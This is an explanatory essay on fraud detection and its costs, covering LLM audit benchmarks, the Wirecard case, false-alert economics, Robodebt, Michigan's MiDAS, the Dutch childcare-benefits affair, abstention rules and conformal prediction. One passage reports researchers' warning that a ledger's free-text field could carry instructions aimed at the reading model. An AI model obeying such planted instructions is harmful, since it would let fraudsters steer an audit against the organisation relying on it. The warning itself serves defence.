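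Rakesh Shaunak, chief executive of the accounting firm MHA, told City AM that his firm had not seen a widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying false data. This is one firm's impression, and it leaves out any forgeries the firm failed to notice. In ACFE's survey, perpetrators forged paper documents in 39% of cases, but that figure does not show how many of the forgeries were made with AI.

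A company could estimate the share of its receipts that are false by asking merchants about a random sample. If three out of 1,000 were false, the estimate would be 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.9%. Counting the receipts that a forgery detector flags would not give a reliable estimate, because the detector misses some forgeries and flags some genuine receipts.

Forgery methods change, so a detector trained on older forgeries may look for altered digits or mismatched fonts that a receipt generated from scratch may not have. Shaunak also said that finance teams increasingly use AI to draft explanations and technical papers, so checking for signs of AI instead could flag honest documents. For a purchase on a company card, the card issuer's record shows whether the payment took place, whatever the receipt looks like.

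### Can language models do better?

Language models can read text that most detectors ignore. In principle, a model could compare a contract with the invoices and ledger entries that should follow from it, and notice that a partner's invoices never have numbers. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir et al., December 2025) tested a narrower use, giving models the fields of each journal entry, including its description, but no contracts or bank statements.

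The baselines on the synthetic ledger were the audit rules and an isolation forest, which found all 50 anomalies but wrongly flagged 169 ordinary entries. Three of the six language models produced fewer false positives: Mistral 8B with 12, Gemma 7B with 68 and Llama 3.1 8B with 78, although Llama missed 11 anomalies. A larger Mistral model with 22 billion parameters wrongly flagged 711 entries, so a bigger model was not necessarily better.

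The paper's precision figures are higher than those in the rest of this discussion because they seem to be averages over anomalous and ordinary entries. For example, it reports a precision of 0.61 for the isolation forest, but only 50 of the 219 entries the forest flagged (23%) were anomalies.

The researchers also ran the models on 5,000 transactions from a real ledger, where audit rules had labelled 329 as anomalies. The full prompt contained the isolation forest's prediction and statistics about the ledger, such as percentiles of the amounts and how often each user appeared. The table shows how many of the 329 anomalies each model found, followed by its number of false positives.

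| Model | Full prompt | Without the isolation forest | Without the forest or the statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 323 found, 740 false | 259 found, 543 false | 23 found, 290 false |
| Gemma 7B | 256 found, 32 false | 311 found, 1,973 false | 71 found, 104 false |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 282 found, 1,369 false | 267 found, 1,232 false | 112 found, 1,668 false |

The isolation forest alone found 315 and wrongly flagged 719. Gemma 2B's results with the full prompt are so close to these that the model may have mostly repeated the forest's output. The middle entry for Gemma 7B may be unreliable because the paper's counts for it add up to 5,300 transactions instead of 5,000.

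Without the isolation forest, Gemma 2B found 79% of the anomalies when it had the ledger statistics and 7% when it did not. The statistics might matter less when the model also has the forest's verdict, but the researchers did not test a prompt with the verdict but not the statistics.

The models evidently needed to know what was usual in the ledger to recognise anomalies. Because they worked as anomaly detectors in this test, the results are little evidence of whether they can catch fraud whose entries look normal. Kadir and colleagues also warn that a free-text field could contain instructions to the model. A language model's advantage comes from reading such text, which a fraudster may have written.

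### What the 2026 benchmarks measure

*AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) used real fraud cases to test eight language models on three tasks. It drew on company filings and SEC enforcement releases for 84 companies. The last column shows the score a program would get by always giving the most common answer.

| Task | Cases | GPT-5.5 | Best model | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
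| Is management's explanation of the results correct or misleading? | 34 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Is this passage from a company's report misleading? | 294 | 4.1% | 24.5% | 100% |
| Which of five kinds of manipulation is this? | 295 | 52.2% | 52.2% | 37.3% |

Every explanation and passage in the first two tasks was misleading. Without honest examples, the test cannot measure whether a model can tell misleading text from honest text, because a model that flagged every company would get full marks.

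The models also received very different information in each task. The first task gave them the corrected accounts, which exist only after somebody has found the problem. The third gave them a description of the misconduct to classify by type, so it tested classification of a known fraud rather than detection.

The second task is closest to the problem of normal-looking records, because the paper defines it as judging the passage alone. GPT-5.5 called only 12 of the 294 passages misleading. Some of the low score may reflect poor judgement by the models, but some may be because the passage didn't contain the answer. A false statement that sales grew because of strong demand can read exactly like a true one, and the people who labelled the passages had the enforcement evidence as well.

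Two other benchmarks mainly test consistency. *FinVerBench* (2026) changes numbers in real filings and checks whether models notice that the financial statements no longer agree. A fraudster who changed all the related figures would leave no mismatch to notice. *FinAuditing* (2025) tests whether models can work with the structured data in company filings. On one of its matching tasks, DeepSeek-V3, the best of the general models listed, found a correct match within 20 suggestions 12% of the time, though newer models may do better.

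Liu and colleagues use five categories that cover known kinds of manipulation, such as booking revenue too early or delaying expenses. They do not set aside any scheme as unfamiliar.

It would be hard to keep a fraud scheme out of a language model's training data, which probably includes years of news, court papers and textbooks about famous frauds. A model given a well-known company's old accounts may recognise the company and recall the outcome. *FinVerBench* mentions a similar debate about whether financial language models reason or remember. This doubt applies mainly to high scores, and GPT-5.5's score of 4.1% gives no sign that it was recalling the enforcement cases.

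Researchers could reduce the problem by removing names and other identifying details, or by using only frauds that became public after the model's training data ended, but neither step removes familiar schemes.

### Evidence from outside the company

An auditor can avoid relying on the company's documents by asking the bank or customer directly. The auditor has to choose the contact details and receive the reply, because a company that forges statements can also supply a false address.

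The reply also has to come from someone who knows the facts and isn't involved in the fraud. Wirecard's trustee was nominally an outsider, but the letters in its name were false, whoever wrote them. The Munich Higher Regional Court said that account statements would easily have shown that the money was missing. But the statements would have had to come from OCBC, because Wirecard's side said that the auditors had already seen some at a meeting.

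OCBC released the trustee's records under a court order, and an auditor would probably have needed the trustee's permission to see them. If the trustee had refused, the auditor could have declined to accept the money as an asset. The judges similarly wrote that the company could not count balances without evidence of where they were, even if the money had existed in other accounts.

Confirmation works well against a few large false balances or many small ones. In Wirecard's case, asking one bank about a handful of accounts would have covered sums worth 41% of the balance sheet total. If 5% of a company's customers are fictitious, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one customer in 2,000 is fictitious, that chance falls to 3%, so auditors also need to confirm the largest balances separately.

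Physical inspection is most useful for things an auditor can see and count, such as goods in a warehouse, and less useful for services. EY's auditors visited one of Wirecard's partners each year, but a visit can confirm that a company has an office without showing that it processes payments. Esther Mallowah of the accountants' body ICAEW told City AM that auditors may have to be present when somebody produces key evidence. For example, they could watch an employee log in to the bank's website and download a statement.

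Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, and an auditor can use one to decide what to check. But a tip isn't proof, and the person who receives it may draw the wrong conclusion. EY, Wirecard's auditor, learned of a whistleblower's allegations in late summer 2016, almost four years before Wirecard collapsed. EY's forensic specialists investigated, and EY then approved the accounts for 2016, 2017 and 2018 without qualification.

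## What do errors on rare cases cost?

Wirecard's €1.9 billion and a false receipt for an €18 taxi ride each count as one missed fraud. A system can therefore have high recall and still miss most of the money. It can also make the opposite error and flag an honest person with unusual circumstances, who may then face a demand for money they do not owe.

### Recall by value

Suppose a company suffers 1,000 frauds in a year. Of these, 950 are of familiar kinds and cost $1,000 each, while 50 are new and cost $100,000 each. The company's detection system catches most of the familiar frauds and few of the new ones.

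| | Frauds | Caught | Total loss | Loss from caught frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 950 | 893 | $950,000 | $893,000 |
| New | 50 | 5 | $5,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 898 | $5,950,000 | $1,393,000 |

The system's recall by count is 898/1,000, or 89.8%. Recall by value weights each fraud by its loss:

recall by value = loss from flagged frauds / loss from all frauds

Here it is 1,393,000/5,950,000, or 23.4%.

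If the company improved the system to catch all 950 familiar frauds, recall by count would rise to 95.5%, but the 57 extra catches would be worth only $57,000. Catching one more new fraud would be worth $100,000 but would raise recall by count by only 0.1 percentage points. A fraud team that reports only recall by count therefore has little reason to pursue new frauds.

A few large cases can decide recall by value. With one additional fraud of $20 million, the same company's recall by value would be 82% if the system caught that fraud and 5% if it missed it. Since real losses are also concentrated in a few large cases, a test should report both measures and the number of large frauds behind them. Each loss should also be measured as the amount the fraud would have cost if nobody had stopped it. Otherwise, stopping a scheme in its first week, at $2,000, counts as a small success even if the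 scheme would have grown to $200,000.

### When is a case worth opening?

Let p be the probability that a case is fraudulent, L the loss that a review could still prevent or recover, and C the cost of the review. If nobody opens the case, the expected loss is p × L. If somebody does, and a review always uncovers the fraud, the cost is C. Opening the case is therefore worthwhile when:

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

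If a review costs $50, the threshold is 1% for a possible loss of $5,000 and 0.01% for a possible loss of $500,000. If reviewers recognise only half of the frauds they see, both thresholds double. If the money has already gone to an account from which it can't be recovered, L is close to zero, although the review may still prevent the next payment.

A bank that reviews only payments with a fraud probability above 50%, whatever their size, would let through a $500,000 payment with a 40% chance of fraud. It would accept an expected loss of $200,000 to save the $50 cost of a review.

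The rule requires the most accurate probabilities for the cases the organisation knows least about. If n comparable past payments included no fraud, the true fraud rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To justify skipping review of a $5,000 payment, a company would need about 300 comparable payments without a fraud, and for a $500,000 payment it would need about 30,000. Few companies have made that many payments of that size, and for a kind of payment the company has never made, n is zero.

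The model will assign a fraud probability even to an unfamiliar payment. Suppose it gives a $500,000 payment a probability of 0.005%. The expected loss is then $25, so the company skips the $50 review and lets the payment go through. If the true probability is 2%, the expected loss is $10,000. The company could not tell from the score that it was too low by a factor of 400.

For very large payments, the company could ignore the score and review them all. If it made 2,000 payments of $500,000 in a year, reviewing them at $50 each would cost $100,000, and preventing one fraud would pay for five years of reviews. But this is worthwhile only because a review costs so little and the honest supplier barely notices it, and a false alert often costs much more.

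### What false alerts cost auditors, investors and regulators

Beneish and Vorst (2022), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, compared seven models for predicting accounting fraud by the money they would save or cost the people who used them. They made separate estimates for auditors, investors and regulators. Only flagged companies enter the calculation, because a fraud that the model misses costs the same as it would have without a model:

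net benefit = (cost of the missed frauds that the model avoids) − (cost of the false alerts that it causes)

In a conference presentation, *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research* (Beneish, 2023), Beneish worked through an example for auditors. The data run from 1979 to 2016 and contain about 310 fraudulent companies and 136,000 observations without fraud. A model with 70% recall that also flags 40% of the honest observations would give these results:

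| | Number flagged | Average value to the auditor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 217 | saves $156 million | $33.85 billion saved |
| Honest companies | 54,400 | costs $1.2 million | $65.28 billion spent |

At these averages, an auditor breaks even at 130 false alerts for each fraud, and this model produces about 250. Beneish and Vorst found that even the best models produced more than 100 false alerts for each fraud, and that all seven models they studied were too expensive for auditors.

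That verdict depends on the size of the frauds caught and on the base rate. The average saving of $156 million is 24 times the median of $6.5 million, so nearly all of the benefit comes from a few enormous frauds, and a model that missed those would do far worse than the table suggests. In an illustration from the Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, 60 of 10,000 companies are fraudulent. A model with the same recall and false-alert rate flags 42 of them along with 3,976 honest companies, or about 95 false alerts per fraud, and at Beneish's average costs the auditors would come out $1.8 billion ahead. The presentation's base rate is lower, at about 0.2%, and may be too low, because it seems to count each fraudulent company once and each honest company once a year. However, Beneish and Vorst also tested groups of companies in which misreporting was more likely, and the models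 were still too expensive for auditors.

Some of the 54,400 "honest" observations are probably undetected frauds, if Dyck and colleagues are right that about two-thirds of corporate fraud stays hidden. That helps the auditor's finances very little, since a fraud that never comes to light brings no lawsuit, but it matters more to shareholders.

Two models gave investors a net benefit: the M-Score, and the F-Score when investors used a stricter threshold. This may be because an investor can sell a suspicious share and risk only the return it would have earned, while an auditor has to investigate. Several models gave a net benefit to regulators, who can open only so many investigations, which limits the cost of false alerts. An earlier version, *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2021), adds that newer models' higher recall came with more false alerts, and that the remaining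 models benefited investors only among companies at extreme risk of misreporting.

Beneish devised the M-Score in the 1990s, so he had an interest in the comparison that it won. The score is a weighted sum of eight measures from a company's accounts, such as how much longer customers are taking to pay than they did the year before. Beneish reports that the M-Score flagged Wirecard's 2017 accounts, mainly because of fast growth and a large gap between profits and cash, and gave a 12% probability of manipulation. It did not flag the telecoms company WorldCom in 2001 or the British contractor Carillion in 2016. If an auditor had accepted the 12% estimate and applied the average costs above, the expected saving on Wirecard would have been about $19 million, far more than the $1.2 million cost of a false alert. But Beneish chose these well-known scandals afterwards, and they don't show how many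 honest companies had scores like Wirecard's.

### Robodebt and irregular incomes

People on benefits often lack the lawyers and accountants that a company usually has when an auditor wrongly suspects it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, raised debts against such people. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a program took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of a period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the two differed, the person had to explain why, and the scheme raised a debt against anyone who did not provide enough information.

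Suppose that, under invented benefit rules, a casual worker can claim A$600 a fortnight. She can earn A$200 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. She works in 13 of the year's 26 fortnights and earns A$2,000 in each. In the other 13 she earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives the full A$600 each time.

| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
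|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | not claimed | A$200 |

Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200), or A$200. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, A$5,200 in all, though she owes nothing.

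Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight but reported zero in the same 13 fortnights would have the same annual income and the same reports as the honest worker, who earned nothing in those fortnights. No threshold or better model could tell the two apart using only those two records. That required payslips or bank statements, which many people no longer had or did not know they needed.

Robodebt used a fixed rule, so it had no training distribution and did not fail because of unfamiliar data. Irregular work was also not rare among the people it examined. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) noted that many people on benefits have casual, part-time or intermittent jobs. Income averaging suits someone with a steady wage all year, but such a person is less likely to need benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging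 lacked basic common sense*, an expert's summary of their own report to the royal commission into the scheme, says averaging also works badly for students because Australia's tax year and academic year do not coincide.

According to the court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, taking it from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. These figures do not give an error rate, because the debts were unlawful for relying on averaging alone, and some of the people had in fact been overpaid. In 2021 the court counted about 13,000 people who did owe a debt but had repaid more than they owed. The government cancelled every debt that it had based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

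A first settlement in 2021 added A$112 million to the cost of the refunds. In June 2026 the court replaced it with a new settlement that includes A$475 million in compensation. The new settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of somebody pursued under the scheme, and the judge wrote that many deaths connected to a Robodebt were documented. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds all the debts claimed under the scheme.

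Much of this harm came from decisions about procedure. The government could have used averaging as a cheap way to choose whose payslips to request. Instead, it treated a missing explanation as proof of a debt, and it continued to do so after many tribunal decisions had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and accused people of fraud. Its system, MiDAS, decided fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers had reported for each quarter. If an employer did not list wages by week, the program divided the total equally among the quarter's 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income.

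Under Michigan law, fraud required an overpayment and an intentional falsehood. To establish intent, MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire that asked whether they had deliberately given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. If a claimant answered "I needed the money" to the second question, MiDAS classified the case as fraud, even if they had denied any intent in the first. It did the same if a claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. MiDAS could examine claims up to six years old, so some of the questionnaires went to people who had moved or had stopped checking their account.

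A claimant's failure to answer is weak evidence of fraud. Suppose 60% of fraudsters and 50% of honest claimants don't answer. A missing answer then multiplies the odds of fraud by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, raising a 10% probability to about 12%. MiDAS treated a missing answer as proof of fraud. When the agency later reviewed its decisions, examiners overturned every finding of fraud that rested only on a missing answer.

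Published error rates for MiDAS differ because the reviews covered different cases. The best-known figure, 93%, comes from a first state review, as reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That review covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). A fuller review followed. The Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives that review's results for cases that had not gone to appeal.

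| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both | 62,784 | about 70% |

About 15% of the purely automatic findings were correct, judged by the agency's own later decisions. Investigators did better, but the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases, so the difference may not be due to human judgement. Staff could also decide a case with the same fixed decision trees that the program used, which may be why estimates of the program's role vary so much. The agency's review lists 64% of cases as decided by computer, but the court cites an agency estimate that only 14.8% of findings might have come from what claimants in an earlier lawsuit called auto-adjudication.

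The agency also said that in most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. If that is right, the comparison of records often found a real overpayment, and the serious error was the program's later classification of it as fraud. In other cases, the agency found that people had earned their wages outside the weeks for which they had claimed benefits. Dividing a quarter's wages by 13 would wrongly assign some of those wages to the weeks they claimed.

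For an overpayment of $500 or more, a fraud finding added a penalty of four times that amount, plus interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the federal lawsuit is named, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. Other people lost homes or cars, or went bankrupt, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

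The review covered 49,910 people, and the agency set out to refund $20.8 million. A separate lawsuit in the state courts ended in 2024 with another $20 million for about 3,000 people, though Carr puts the number of wrongly accused at about 40,000. One reason for the gap is that Michigan's Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, a limit described in the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

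The federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, went worse for the claimants. In 2023 an appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors. By then only four claimants remained, and the judges found that each had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money. The judges also found that no earlier case had clearly established that the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional, but they did not decide whether they were.

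### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority scored applications for childcare benefit with a model that had learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications, and staff examined the applications with the highest scores. Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS's fraud findings depended on a model of this kind. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the Dutch model's use of applicants' nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

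But the model was only one source of accusations. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency the parents used. Once a family was under suspicion, the tax authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. If a parent had received €12,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her share of the fees, the authority could reclaim the full €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this practice until October 2019.

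The affair affected tens of thousands of parents. The government promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each and resigned in January 2021. Removing nationality from the model would have made it select families more fairly, but even a model that identified incorrect applications perfectly would have sent parents with a €300 gap in their paperwork into a process that could cost them €12,000.

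### Thresholds and what an alert sets in motion

An organisation that misses expensive frauds can catch more fraud by lowering its threshold for everyone, but it will also flag more honest people. Suppose a benefit agency has 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. With a high threshold, it flags 500 of the frauds and 1% of the honest claims. With a lower one, it flags 700 of the frauds and 10% of the honest claims. The change catches 200 more frauds and puts 8,910 more honest people under suspicion, about 45 for each extra fraud. Honest people with unusual claims would be flagged disproportionately, because those claims tend to have higher scores. The agency would still miss a new fraud that the model scores as almost certainly honest. Raising the threshold would flag fewer honest people but miss more fraud.

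How bad this trade is depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. The rule for opening a case can include this. Let H be the harm that a false alert does to an honest person. Acting on a case is then worthwhile when:

p × L > C + (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > (C + H) / (L + H)

For an overpayment the size of Cahoo's, $7,095, and a $50 review, the threshold is 0.7% if an alert leads only to a harmless phone call, because H is zero. If the alert automatically leads to a demand for the benefits plus the penalty, an honest person could lose $35,475, and the threshold rises to 83%. A score of 5% from the same model on the same claim would therefore justify the phone call but be far too low to justify the demand.

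## Which cases should a person review?

An agency may have 5,000 cases worth opening but only enough staff to review 100. Reviewing the 100 highest-scoring cases finds the most fraud if the scores are right, but it doesn't test whether they are right for the cases that the system ranks low. Those 100 reviews may also have to cover cases the system cannot decide, payments too large to leave to a score, and cases it does not flag, so using more reviews for one purpose leaves fewer for the others.

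### When a system should refuse to decide

A system that can approve a payment, block it or refer it to a person needs a rule for when to refer. Refusing to decide is called abstention, and Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, trace the idea to a rule by Chow. The system should refer a case when even its cheaper automatic decision has an expected error cost above the cost of a review. With p as the probability of fraud, L the loss from a missed fraud, H the harm of blocking an honest payment and C the cost of a review, it refers when:

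min(p × L, (1 − p) × H) > C

Suppose L is $1,000, H is $50 and C is $10. Approving is cheaper than a review if p is below 1%, and blocking is cheaper if p is above 80%, so the system refers the cases in between to a person. The expected error cost peaks at about $48, when p is 4.8%. If a review cost more than that, the system should decide every case itself.

The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. If they are wrong in 10% of cases, the range of fraud probabilities worth referring shrinks to 1.7% to 24%. Above 24%, blocking the payment costs less than paying a reviewer who will approve one fraud in ten.

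Chow's rule also assumes that p is accurate. It refers cases with ambiguous scores to a person, and these are often familiar cases, such as a type of payment that is fraudulent a tenth of the time. If a new kind of fraud scores only 0.1%, the system calculates an expected loss of $1 and approves the payment.

### Predicting where a person does better

Referring a hard case to a person doesn't help if the person finds it just as hard. Learning to defer uses a model to predict how often a person would be wrong on a given case, so the system can refer the cases where a person is likely to do better than it would.

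In its simple form, the method ignores how many cases each person can review. As *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out, if one fraud analyst is better than her colleagues at everything, the method sends her every case. Suppose Ana is better than Ben at both easy and hard cases. She gets 2% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones wrong, while he gets 4% and 40% wrong. There are 50 cases of each kind, and each analyst can review 50. The expected number of errors is seven if Ana takes the hard cases and Ben the easy ones, and 21 if they swap.

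*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) builds these limits into how cases are assigned. Its system predicts each analyst's errors, then distributes a whole batch of cases to minimize the total cost of errors without overloading anyone. It needs only one analyst's verdict on each past case, whereas earlier methods needed a verdict from every analyst.

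They tested it on fraud detection with teams of nine simulated analysts. Human verdicts are expensive to collect, and Alves (2023) noted in *FiFAR* that no public dataset existed for this kind of fraud research. *FiFAR* supplies one, with 50 simulated analysts who differ in their biases and in the features they rely on. Such data can show whether an assignment method works with limited staff, but the programmer decides how simulated analysts err on unfamiliar cases, so their mistakes may not match those of real analysts.

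To learn which real analysts are good at which cases, the system needs to know which of their verdicts were correct. With selective labels, that is often unknown. If an analyst declines a purchase, for example, nobody may ever find out whether it was fraudulent. A new kind of case has no past verdicts at all, so predicting that a person would do better on it is also an extrapolation.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

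Conformal prediction gives each case a set of plausible labels instead of just one. The set for a payment can contain "fraud", "legitimate", both or neither. If the set contains exactly one label, the system acts on that label, and otherwise a person decides.

In the version that suits rare fraud, the developers take labelled cases that the model did not train on and look at the known frauds and the honest payments separately. Suppose they want 90% coverage, meaning that the set of labels includes the true one 90% of the time. They find that 90% of the frauds score at least 2% and 90% of the honest payments score at most 8%. A new payment then gets the label "fraud" if it scores at least 2%, and "legitimate" if it scores at most 8%. Payments scoring from 2% to 8% get both labels and go to a person.

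With one score and two labels, the method amounts to choosing two thresholds. It adds a guarantee that if new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, the set will contain the true label with at least the chosen probability. This holds however bad the model is, but a worse model produces more sets that contain both labels.

A set with both labels counts as correct, so 90% coverage of fraud does not mean that the system detects 90% of it. In the example, up to 10,000 of every 100,000 honest payments would score above 8%, carry only the fraud label and be blocked, so a bank would need a much stricter target for honest customers. It would also need at least nine known frauds. With n frauds, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, counting down from the highest. With fewer than nine, that position does not exist, and the method can guarantee 90% coverage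 only by putting "fraud" in every set.

Singh and colleagues treat an empty set as a sign that a payment has unusual features. That is doubtful here, because the set depends only on the payment's score. If 90% of frauds scored at least 60%, payments scoring between 8% and 60% would get neither label, but this would show only that their scores were middling. A payment with unusual features and a score of 0.1% would still be labelled "legitimate" and go through.

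### How an average guarantee hides a failing group

The simplest form of conformal prediction sets one threshold for all cases and guarantees coverage only on average. If 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a system could reach 90% coverage by covering 9,000 honest payments and none of the frauds. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a model has memorised the 90% of cases that it saw in training and fails on all the others.

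Singh and colleagues ran 3,150 tests on 15 datasets with a rare class. On the most unbalanced data, the average method covered less than 1% of the rare cases. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised coverage of the rare class by 61.7 percentage points on average. One of the datasets consists of card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent. Others concern oil spills, truck parts and the like, so the average gain is weak evidence about fraud in particular.

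They also calculated the highest review cost at which referral pays for itself:

break-even review cost = (error cost without referral − error cost with referral) / number of cases referred

If referring 400 payments reduced the cost of errors from $9,000 to $3,000, the break-even cost would be $15 a review. This calculation assumes the reviewer is always right, so the true figure would be lower.

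Coverage was similar in a test on money laundering. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), separate thresholds covered between 86.6% and 99.8% of illicit transactions across three models and four target levels. The researchers propose that a person review the transactions whose sets contain both labels. Like any coverage figure, the 99.8% includes transactions that the system could not decide.

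A separate guarantee for fraud is still an average over all frauds. Like high recall, it can therefore hold even if the system covers none of the new kinds. Developers can set thresholds for smaller groups, but only for groups they can define and have labelled cases for. Zhou and colleagues note that a guarantee for every individual case is generally impossible without strong assumptions or sets too large to be useful.

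### When the data shift

None of these guarantees holds when new cases stop resembling the labelled ones. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight prediction tasks on supply-chain data into the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. In the worst cases, the models became more confident as they went wrong. Three standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results hardly correlated with the size of the drop in coverage (a correlation of 0.19 at most). A fraud team using such tests could learn that its data had changed, but not whether its model still worked.

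Zhou and colleagues use a small set of recent labelled cases to train a second model that predicts whether the original model is right, based on signals such as the original model's confidence and the distance of a case from the training data. The system can then be cautious about cases where the original model tends to fail. In tests where 10% of the data had shifted, standard conformal prediction kept its average coverage at 90% but fell well short of that on the unreliable cases, while the new method came much closer.

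Those tests used artificial data and images, and their calibration sets had 200 to 5,000 labelled cases. At a fraud rate of 0.1%, 5,000 randomly chosen payments would contain about five frauds, which is very few for learning where a model misses fraud.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious the drawbacks of abstention can be. The researchers tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message. Their system estimates the risk that an answer is wrong and abstains when that risk exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the system starts with the strictest candidate and loosens it as long as labelled data support an error rate below the target. The researchers tested the system on nine kinds of shifted data, with three runs each.

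The table shows results for a target of at most 10% errors among answered questions. The last figure in each cell is the number of tests, out of 27, in which the error rate exceeded that target.

| Rule for abstaining | Small model: answered, errors, tests over target | Larger model: answered, errors, tests over target |
|---|---|---|
| Model's highest probability | 43.4%, 16.0%, 15 | 55.5%, 7.7%, 5 |
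| Conformal sets | 53.6%, 24.5%, 14 | 73.8%, 12.1%, 9 |
| Learned risk, uncertainty signals only | 37.9%, 6.4%, 5 | 55.8%, 4.8%, 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 33.3%, 5.2%, 4 | 60.1%, 6.2%, 6 |

Learning the risk of error clearly helped the small model. The rest of the system, which also checks how far a question lies from familiar data, added little. When the researchers lowered the target to 5%, the full system never exceeded it, but only because it answered none of the shifted questions with the small model and 1.4% with the larger one. Saeed and colleagues call this result vacuous and say no guarantee is possible for a shift the system has not seen.

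The most relevant test for new kinds of fraud removed the correct option from each question, so every remaining answer was wrong. A fraud classifier trained on three schemes likewise has no correct label for a fourth. The full system abstained on only about 40% of these questions, and with the larger model the share ranged from 14% to 72% between runs. The test used language tasks, so the percentages may be quite different for payments.

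### Making automation wait for evidence

The methods so far let the system decide unless it has a reason to abstain. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, reverses this for fraud teams. A person decides every case in a range of scores until random checks show that automatic decisions in that range are safe enough. The condition is:

upper limit on the past error rate + (allowed change per week × average age of the checks in weeks) ≤ permitted error rate

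Suppose a bank permits one fraud in 100 automatically approved payments. With no allowance for change, it needs about 300 random checks without a fraud for 95% confidence. If it allows for the error rate to rise by 0.1 percentage points a week, and the checks are six weeks old on average because labels arrive late, only 0.4 points of the permitted 1% remain, and it needs about 750. If the checks are ten weeks old, no number of them is enough. (Deng's method demands more checks than this, because it spreads its confidence over many thresholds and periods.)

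The bank has to assume how much has changed. Deng proves that past labels alone can never certify today's decisions, because the same history is compatible with all of those decisions being right and with all of them being wrong. If the bank assumes too little change, the guarantee weakens accordingly.

Deng tested the method on three datasets, using simulated checks and assuming no change. The last column is calculated from the other two.

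| Data | Decided automatically | Total reviews, as a share of all cases | Automatic decisions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 84.4% | 24.1% | about 10% |
| Card payments (ULB-Worldline) | 67.4% | 46.0% | about 20% |
| Bitcoin (Elliptic++) | 81.3% | 43.1% | about 30% |

Even the lowest of these workloads would require 241,000 reviews at a bank with a million payments. Fewer checks would reduce the work at first, but the bank would wait longer before it could automate anything. The method is mainly useful for showing how much evidence is needed to support a promise about automatic decisions, and few organisations have that much.

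### Too many exceptions

Internal auditors have struggled for decades with software that flags more records than they can read. In continuous auditing, a program checks all of an organisation's records and reports exceptions, which may be errors or false alarms. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* (Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) describes pilot projects that produced more exceptions than audit departments could investigate. Some researchers have suggested turning off alarms. In one earlier study of duplicate payments, 6,980 exceptions contained seven real errors. When the exceptions were ranked, auditors could find four of the seven errors by reading about 800 exceptions.

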